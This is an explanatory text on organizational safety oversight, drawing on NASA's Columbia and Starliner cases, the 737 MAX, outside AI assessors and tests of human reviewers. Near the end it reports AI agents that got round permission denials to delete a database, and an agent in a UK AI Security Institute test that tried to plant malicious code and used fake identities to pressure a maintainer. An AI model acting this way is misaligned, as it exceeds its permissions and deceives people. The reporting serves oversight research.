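An organization that sets its own safety rules can loosen them whenever they conflict with its schedule. One remedy is an independent technical authority, a body that controls technical requirements and waivers and does not report to anyone responsible for schedule or cost. The best-known proposal for one came after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, 17 years after Challenger.

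### How foam strikes became a maintenance matter

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the tiles and panels that protected the shuttle during re-entry were fragile. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Photographs showed foam coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images.

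After each landing, technicians repaired the gouges in the tiles. Over the years, managers came to think of foam mainly as extra repair work between flights. The view of O-ring damage had changed in much the same way, from a violation of the design to expected wear.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the tank during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and dented the base of a booster. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, the label for problems that engineers had to track and resolve. They asked for a study instead and let its deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

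Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, and little more than a minute later a piece of foam about two feet long hit its left wing. According to a case study by NASA (2011), nobody noticed until a routine review of launch photos the next day. Engineers tried to get military pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue the idea. The managers believed foam could do no worse than lengthen repairs. Engineers had to show that something was wrong, as they had on the night before the Challenger launch, and this time they needed the pictures to do it.

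On February 1, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. The Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* reported that month that NASA officials at first doubted that the foam was responsible. In July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, making a hole about 16 inches across.

### Why the reforms after Challenger did not last

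NASA created a safety office at headquarters that was independent of the shuttle program, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reported that the shuttle's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. The headquarters office could set policy, but the safety staff who worked on the shuttle depended on the program and the space centers for funding. NASA also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to Warwick's coverage of the investigation for FlightGlobal.

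Waivers had also piled up. The shuttle had 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) were flying under a waiver. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Each one presumably made sense when it was signed, but by 2003 nobody could say what their combined effect was.

According to Warwick, the investigators had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. They wanted a structure that would still work after people stopped worrying.

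### What the board recommended

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* call for an independent "Technical Engineering Authority" that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before flying again, but the authority did not have to be working by then.

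Most of these features block a route by which NASA's standards had already slipped.

| Feature of the authority | Route of drift it blocks |
|---|---|
| Develops and maintains the technical standards | Engineers who can't meet a standard on schedule relax it, as happened with the cracked turbine blades |
| Is the only body that can grant waivers | A manager who needs to launch waives his own constraint, as happened with the O-rings |
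| Decides what is and is not an anomaly | Familiar damage drops out of the problem reports |
| Owns the hazard reports and analyzes trends across the whole system | Reviewers compare each flight only with the last few, and one part at a time |
| Independently verifies that a shuttle is ready to launch | Senior managers see only the evidence that the program sends up |
| Gets its money from headquarters | A program that is short of money cuts the people who check it |
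| Has no responsibility for schedule or cost | The same person has to weigh a danger against a deadline |

The authority would also approve the terms for recertifying the aging shuttles. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, summed up the idea by saying that the program "should not be deciding its own margins".

The board had working examples in mind, including the US Navy's submarine safety program, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Its project managers can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under that program. This is encouraging, but the Navy also improved its inspections and record-keeping, so the separation of powers can't be the whole explanation.

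An independent authority is a better defense against normalization of deviance than against practical drift. It can refuse to loosen a standard, but it learns about departures mainly from waiver requests, which the nurses who shared their passwords would never have made.

### NASA's successive versions

NASA first responded by setting up the Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to do independent tests and analysis for any program. The center could give a second opinion but could not forbid anything.

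The technical authority came next, held by NASA's chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers called warrant holders. Each was responsible for a system such as the shuttle or a discipline such as structures. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers working closer to the programs, to tell them what was going on.

In 2006 NASA replaced this arrangement with its current one, which has three technical authorities: one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medicine. Their representatives work alongside each program but get their pay and orders from outside it. A program manager needs their agreement before accepting a serious safety risk. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up one level at a time, to NASA's administrator if necessary. Engineers can use the same route to file a formal dissent. For a crewed mission, senior officials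 hear and settle these dissents at the agency's flight readiness review, according to NASA (2024).

This is weaker than what the board proposed, because the agency's leaders can accept a risk over the authorities' objections. In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, the chief engineer and the head of safety voted against launching because foam could still come off some brackets on the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle.

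The flight's success is weak evidence about who was right, but the person who accepted the risk had heard the objections directly from the people who held them. In 1986, by contrast, Marshall's director did not know that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

### How the authority itself could decay

Leveson, whose team also analyzed the shootdown over Iraq, studied NASA's first version of the authority in 2005, while it was still new. Her team treated the authority as another safety control that could fail and looked for ways it might do so. It might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe and lose support as a result, or decide too late to matter. It might also decide correctly but have no effect on what people built and flew. Leveson later used the study as an example in her book *Engineering a Safer World*.

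The team then simulated the authority's future with system dynamics, the method that Morrison and Wears used for Rasmussen's model. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues report in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* that they ran the model 200 times with different starting assumptions, and it behaved in two quite different ways.

In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority succeeded and risk stayed low for a long time, but its influence eventually began to fade. As problems became rarer, safety seemed solved, and money and attention went elsewhere. In the remaining runs, the authority never gained enough support to become effective, and the program moved quickly toward high risk.

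In the simulation, waivers piled up only when the program was already in danger. The number of incidents under investigation rose earlier, so it may be a better warning sign. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people respond to success, but the successful runs resemble what had already happened to the safety office that NASA created after Challenger.

An authority can be useful without refusing often, but one that refuses a little less often each year can lose most of its effect. In the random walk used earlier to illustrate Rasmussen's model, 55% of changes go toward the safety limit and each covers a twentieth of the distance. Without an authority, the company reaches the safety limit before economic failure 98% of the time. This falls to 39% if an authority refuses one in five of the changes toward the limit, but only to 87% if it refuses one in ten.

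### Starliner

SpaceNews wrote in September 2024 that the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule had tested the changes after Columbia more than any other mission in two decades. NASA had given Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). As Starliner approached the station with two astronauts in June 2024, five thrusters shut down and the crew temporarily lost full control. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

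Engineers then argued for more than two months about whether the astronauts could safely return in the capsule. Boeing said they could. On August 24, every NASA organization polled at the flight readiness review, including all three technical authorities and the Engineering and Safety Center, favored bringing it back empty, SpacePolicyOnline reported. During the return, another thruster failed, this one in the section where the crew would have sat. If the one remaining backup had failed too, a crew on board would have died.

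The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) treated this as a success for NASA's safety culture. The panel, which advises NASA and Congress, said the technical authorities had an appropriate voice and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe, without making dissenters prove it was dangerous.

NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, described something much less orderly. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigators drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. Some had felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, the same reversal that Lund described at Thiokol. Others thought optimistic leaders in NASA's commercial crew program and at Boeing were lobbying more than analyzing, and that this discouraged dissent. One person compared arguing the opposite view to "pushing a rock uphill".

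Both accounts may be partly right. The panel attended the formal reviews and relied a good deal on conversations with leaders, so it saw the process at its most careful. The investigators later asked people what the daily meetings had been like. The final decision did require proof of safety, but for much of the summer many engineers believed their job was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

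The formal dissent process was not much help during those weeks. According to The Space Review, when rumors of dissents spread, officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from because NASA had not yet decided anything. An engineer who thinks a discussion is heading the wrong way may need help long before a vote.

The authorities' record before the launch was worse. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and Aerospace America quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitting that investigations of those flights sometimes left a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) also reports that the propulsion system was supposed to be able to bring the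 capsule out of orbit even after two failures, but could not. The flaw dated from early development, and nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

Two of the powers that the Columbia investigators had wanted to give an independent authority were missing or unclear. One was control of waivers. NASA had waived a requirement for backup among the thrusters in the crew's section, apparently without data to justify it, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not tell how NASA had made that decision. One of those thrusters failed on the way home.

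The other was the power to decide what counts as an anomaly. Clark (2025), in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, reports that nobody declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" after Starliner docked, although either would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. The panel concluded that this left it unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, 20 months after the docking.

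The contract also weakened the authorities. The Columbia investigators wrote about a vehicle that NASA owned and whose design it controlled. Under the commercial contracts, NASA was buying a service, and the investigation named NASA's hands-off approach as a root cause because the agency never learned enough about the capsule. Engineers who own a requirement can do little with it if they can't tell whether the hardware meets it. NASA also became more willing to accept risk because it wanted two companies flying crews. Separating engineers from one program's budget could not remove this pressure, because it came from the agency's own policy.

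So the authorities did their job at the final review but had failed to stop several bad decisions earlier. Refusing was also easier than usual in August 2024, because SpaceX's Dragon capsule could bring the astronauts home and the parts of the test that needed a crew were already complete.

In its next annual report, the panel set out four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, enough resources and lasting support from leaders (summarized in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*, 2026). Resources may be the hardest to keep. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960. This is close to the decline Leveson's team had simulated.

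### The Artemis II heat shield

When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon in December 2022, pieces of charred material had broken off its heat shield. NASA had already installed a similar shield on the Artemis II capsule, which was to carry four astronauts. After nearly two years of work, engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. In December 2024, NASA announced that Artemis II would keep its shield but return through the atmosphere on a different path, and that later shields would be built differently.

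This looks uncomfortably like the O-ring case, since NASA again decided to fly a crew with a part that had not performed as designed. But this time engineers looked for the physical cause instead of only checking whether the damage was within past experience. NASA also brought in an independent review team and changed how the capsule would fly. With the O-rings, the main change was a stronger leak test that made some of the damage more common.

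The decision is better evidence that NASA was willing to investigate than that the technical authorities were effective. The agency announced an explanation and a plan, but neither shows whether the authorities changed the outcome or merely agreed to it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had not yet reviewed the engineering when it reported in January 2025, and one of its members had chaired the independent review team, though in a separate capacity. The flight cannot settle the question either, because one safe return is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% by the calculation used for the shuttle's record.

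### When the company checks itself: the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA's technical authorities at least worked for someone other than the program manager. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The law allows this, and the FAA has long relied on it because it has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. The employees represented the regulator, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

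The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the delegation failed. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also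 criticized FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's engineers on other safety questions.

Every document had the required approval, but the people who gave it were paid by the company, and the FAA relied on them for information. A regulator in that position can still refuse a certificate but may not know when it should. Congress tightened the system in December 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

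### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies have mostly written, applied and enforced their own safety policies, as Barkett and colleagues complain. In late 2026, several began to involve outsiders. The table applies three questions from the Columbia and 737 MAX cases to these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who can redact? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations | Anthropic, within narrow limits | It can publish, but has no announced power to stop work |
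| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential information | They can publish, but have no announced power to stop work |
| Outside auditors at six companies | The companies that hire them | Unclear | Unclear, and the commitments are voluntary |

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

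In the first major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but it prevents outsiders from checking much of the evidence for METR's conclusion. METR also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration, which an assessor with no independence would probably not have done.

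Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Both have inside access, but METR lacks the examiners' power. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to stop a practice, and the bank can't switch agencies over findings it dislikes. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement. Banks pay fees that support some of their regulators, so who can withdraw the money may matter more than where it comes from.

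OpenAI described its version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A fixed scope makes the work manageable, but nobody may be responsible for a danger outside it, as with the incidental findings on the Danish CT scans.

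The auditors are the least defined of the three. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before there is an agreed standard to audit against. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one, unless the rules prevent this.

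None of these bodies owns a requirement or grants waivers, so none is an independent technical authority as the Columbia investigators meant the term. They more closely resemble the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which can review and publish but cannot make decisions. Before Starliner's crewed flight, that panel asked NASA's leaders whether decisions about risk might pass to contractors. The leaders said everyone understood who was responsible, and confusion about this became obvious only once the capsule was in trouble.

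A company that only uses AI could create a small authority of its own. At the pension company described earlier, somebody outside customer service could control the rule that reviewers compare every draft with the customer's file. That person's budget would not depend on how quickly replies went out. The team leader who wanted to assign 480 drafts a day would have to ask for a waiver, and somebody would have to sign a statement that reviewers no longer had time to open the file.

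## Other remedies: better procedures, lighter loads and tests of the reviewers

An independent authority can refuse to loosen a rule, but that doesn't give reviewers the time to follow it. If the pension company's reviewers have one minute for a 12-minute check and no time to open a customer's file, the company has to change the check or the workload, and then test whether reviewers catch errors under the new arrangement.

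### Rewriting procedures to fit the work

If an organization revises a procedure with the people who use it, they can choose openly which steps to drop and hear from those who rely on those steps.

In the standby pump example, a 30-minute service had to fit into 20 minutes. The technician skipped reading the procedure because he knew it, so the factory could replace that step with a half-minute notice of what had changed since last month, which would have told him about the new grease. Keeping a torque wrench on a hook beside the pump would save about two minutes of walking. With both changes, the service would take 25.5 minutes, including the full test run and the colleague's inspection. The planner would still have to find another five or six minutes, but would at least know about the shortfall.

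The people who do the job also know how others read the rules. If the English hospital trust had asked its nurses, it would have learned that they thought the second signature covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

Surgical checklists offer some indirect evidence for fitting a procedure to the work. In the original eight-hospital study of the World Health Organization's checklist, each hospital adapted the checklist to its own routine, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. After 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists under a provincial policy, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. Poor fit may partly explain the smaller drop, but Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent, and neither study assigned hospitals at random.

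Rewriting a rule to match practice can also complete the normalization of deviance, as updating the training manual would at the pension company. Before removing a step, someone should write down which danger it guards against and what will guard against that danger afterward.

### Fewer approvals, with time for each

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of overseeing AI agents falls almost entirely on users, who rarely get the means to do it well. They want developers and employers to treat the needs of overseers as being as important as the agent's capability. This is a position paper and does not test how much such support helps.

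Many reviewers of AI outputs spend all day looking for something rare, a task similar to airport security screening. Performance on such tasks often declines within the first 30 minutes, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center. One study of airport screeners found a decline after only ten minutes when the workload was high.

An organization can give each review more time by reviewing less. The pension company pays for about 2,000 minutes of review a day, one minute for each draft. At 12 minutes each, the same people could check 167 drafts, or about 8% of the total. Suppose, as before, that one-minute reviews catch two of the day's ten errors and that a proper check catches 80% of the errors it covers.

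If the company picked the 167 drafts at random, its reviewers would catch fewer than one error a day, which is worse than skimming everything. They would do better only if the selected drafts contained more than a quarter of all the errors. A rule that selected complicated cases, such as pension transfers, might meet that threshold. The company would also need to check a few of the remaining drafts at random to find out what the rule was missing.

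The selection rule can drift too. Each time the reviewers fall behind, a manager can move another type of letter into the group that nobody checks, much as developers added standing rules for their coding agents.

Reviewers who are given protected time can end up just waiting. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had to wait before answering still missed more targets when targets were rare. Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help the physicians in the heart-sound study either.

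### Planted errors at airport checkpoints

A planted error is a mistake that an organization deliberately puts among the items a reviewer checks. Because the organization knows where the planted errors are, it can measure what share of them the reviewer catches. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the screen immediately shows whether it was a test. Many countries require the system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

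*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of whether the scores are reliable and valid. It covers about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The software planted a threat image in 2.9% of bags, and screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

The researchers compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests, with the odds of finding the item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in their score. But screeners scored higher on planted images than on covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch fewer than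 90% of real ones.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets also improves detection. They asked students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When they mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, the students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. In a version with two target letters and eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

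However, when all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain this. If a company plants only wrong amounts in its AI-drafted letters, its reviewers may get better at spotting wrong amounts and still miss a letter that leaves out a deadline.

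### What 20 planted errors can show

Suppose a reviewer catches a share *c* of errors and the company plants 20 of them, all about equally hard to spot. The chance of catching exactly *k* is C(20, *k*) × *c*ᵏ × (1 − *c*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 20. Adding these chances for *k* from 14 to 20 gives the chance of catching at least 14.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of catching at least 14 of 20 |
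|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 6% |

With a pass mark of 14, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will almost certainly pass, while one who catches half will pass about 6% of the time. The test is much worse at separating reviewers in the middle. One who catches 60% will pass about one time in four, and one who catches 70% will fail about four times in ten.

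Most airport screeners differ from one another by less than that. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough only for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions such as who must take the extra training that the EU requires of screeners who score below a threshold, the researchers recommend a stricter standard, which took between 159 and 324 images. An employer checking whether its review works as a whole can combine everyone's results, so it needs far fewer tests of each person.

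The time this takes depends on the workload. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer who skims 480 drafts a day would see 20 planted errors in a day and a half, while one who properly checks 40 a day would need more than three weeks. The software must also remove any planted error that the reviewer misses, so that it doesn't reach a customer.

### When reviewers recognize the tests

Some planted images look artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is straight. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from a European airport, where about one planted image in six had such a flaw. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but the overall effect of the flaws was small. Without them, the airport's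 miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

Flaws were much more common when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray (about 45% of images) than in a bag (about 7%), so airports can avoid many of them. It is harder to stop screeners from becoming familiar with the images. Average scores in Buser and colleagues' study rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so some may have stayed in use for a long time.

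The feedback can mislead too. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who suspects a threat and learns that it was not a test may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Covert tests with real objects help keep screeners expecting real threats.

Managers may also prefer easy tests, because high scores make the reviewers and the managers look good. Once nearly everyone scores above 90%, the test can no longer distinguish good reviewers from very good ones. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images before that happens.

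### Training and nudges

Warning people about automation bias is easy, but physicians in a study by Qazi and colleagues still did worse with flawed advice after a 20-hour course on AI. In June 2026 the group turned to nudges in a randomized trial with physicians using a language model. Nudges are small changes in how people see a choice that leave them free to decide.

If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, a nudge that led physicians to correct an extra 20% of its errors would fix 1% of all cases. It would do more harm than good if it also led them to change more than about 1% of the correct answers to wrong ones. People may also learn to click past a warning that appears beside every recommendation, as they do with permission prompts.

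### Reporting incidents without blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The US aviation reporting system grew out of that crash. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA can't punish them, and the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

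A similar system could help the pension company learn why its reviewers miss errors. Planted errors only measure how often they do, while a reviewer might report that the customer files take four minutes to load. Reviewers will report this only if they can admit, without losing their jobs, that they approved drafts without opening the files.

Reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. People also tend to stop reporting what they have come to see as normal, so a drop in reports may mean that there are fewer problems or that people have got used to them. Reports also don't help unless somebody acts on them. Airline pilots had reported close calls with helicopters around Reagan National for years before the 2025 collision, but the helicopter route stayed where it was.

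### Evidence of safety before proceeding

Engineers at Thiokol, and later some who worked on Columbia and Starliner, felt they had to prove that something was dangerous before anyone would stop. A rule that nothing goes ahead without evidence of safety puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed.

The pension company could apply the same rule before cutting its review time. Suppose it requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the replies it sends contain an error. By the rule of three, somebody would have to recheck about 300 replies under the new arrangement and find no errors. At 12 minutes each, that would take 60 hours, which is affordable for a change that saves dozens of salaries. (A larger sample could allow for a few errors.)

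Waiting also has drawbacks, especially if the new system would prevent harm. A hospital that demands near-certainty before using a good diagnostic tool will give some patients worse diagnoses while it waits. The amount of evidence required before adoption should therefore depend on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

Preparing written evidence of safety can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe to fly. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They were supposed to look for its dangers, but they missed the one that caused the fire.

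### Replacing approval of every action

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and engineer at Amazon Security, has given talks on normalization of deviance since at least 2017. He doubts that having people approve each of an AI agent's actions can work for long. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says that these reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to emergency room nurses who hear too many false alarms.

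Brandwine would make a named person responsible for each agent. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is accountable, even if nobody approved the script. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so the log shows whether a person acted or an agent acted on their behalf.

Amazon combines this with limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and further restrictions depend on the task. Brandwine describes agents that kept trying to delete and recreate a database they were supposed to upgrade. When such an agent is denied permission, it tries another way to do the same thing. He says that explaining why the action would do harm has worked much better, though he doesn't consider any of these measures foolproof.

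Anthropic's test supports his view that approvals are weak, since its automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than people did. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, concludes from that test that people should set boundaries in advance and let the system enforce them. But the check still missed about one command in nine, and Amazon itself still uses human reviewers. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after it lost orders in an incident where an AI agent had drawn its advice from an outdated internal wiki.

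IBM's position overlaps with Brandwine's more than it conflicts. The Next Web reports that IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warns that putting a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". A company can blame the employee who clicked "approve", even if that employee had no real chance of noticing the problem. Harvard JOLT Digest makes a similar legal argument, that people stop paying attention to a reliable system and then bear the liability when it fails.

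The same objection applies to named ownership if the owner can't control the agent. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Brandwine's rule is fair only if the person who deploys an agent can also restrict it and shut it down.

Automated limits can also become a formality. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post, argues that companies may buy automated governance software, show its clean compliance reports as proof of responsibility, and use them to justify deploying AI faster. The software would need testing with planted errors as much as human reviewers do.

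A human reviewer can also be the last defense when the limits are missing. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents had open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the attempt. The institute said that in several cases the outcome had depended only on human vigilance. Cutting off internet access would have been more dependable, but the maintainer had no control over that. Neely advises giving approvers information from a source other than the agent.

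Catching errors is only one reason to have a person review some decisions. Someone who loses a benefit or an insurance payment may have circumstances that no rule anticipated, and needs somebody who can listen, change the decision and take responsibility for it. Patients whose claims Cigna denied in batches had no such person. An insurer could let software approve routine claims so that its doctors have time to read the files of patients whose claims it is about to deny.
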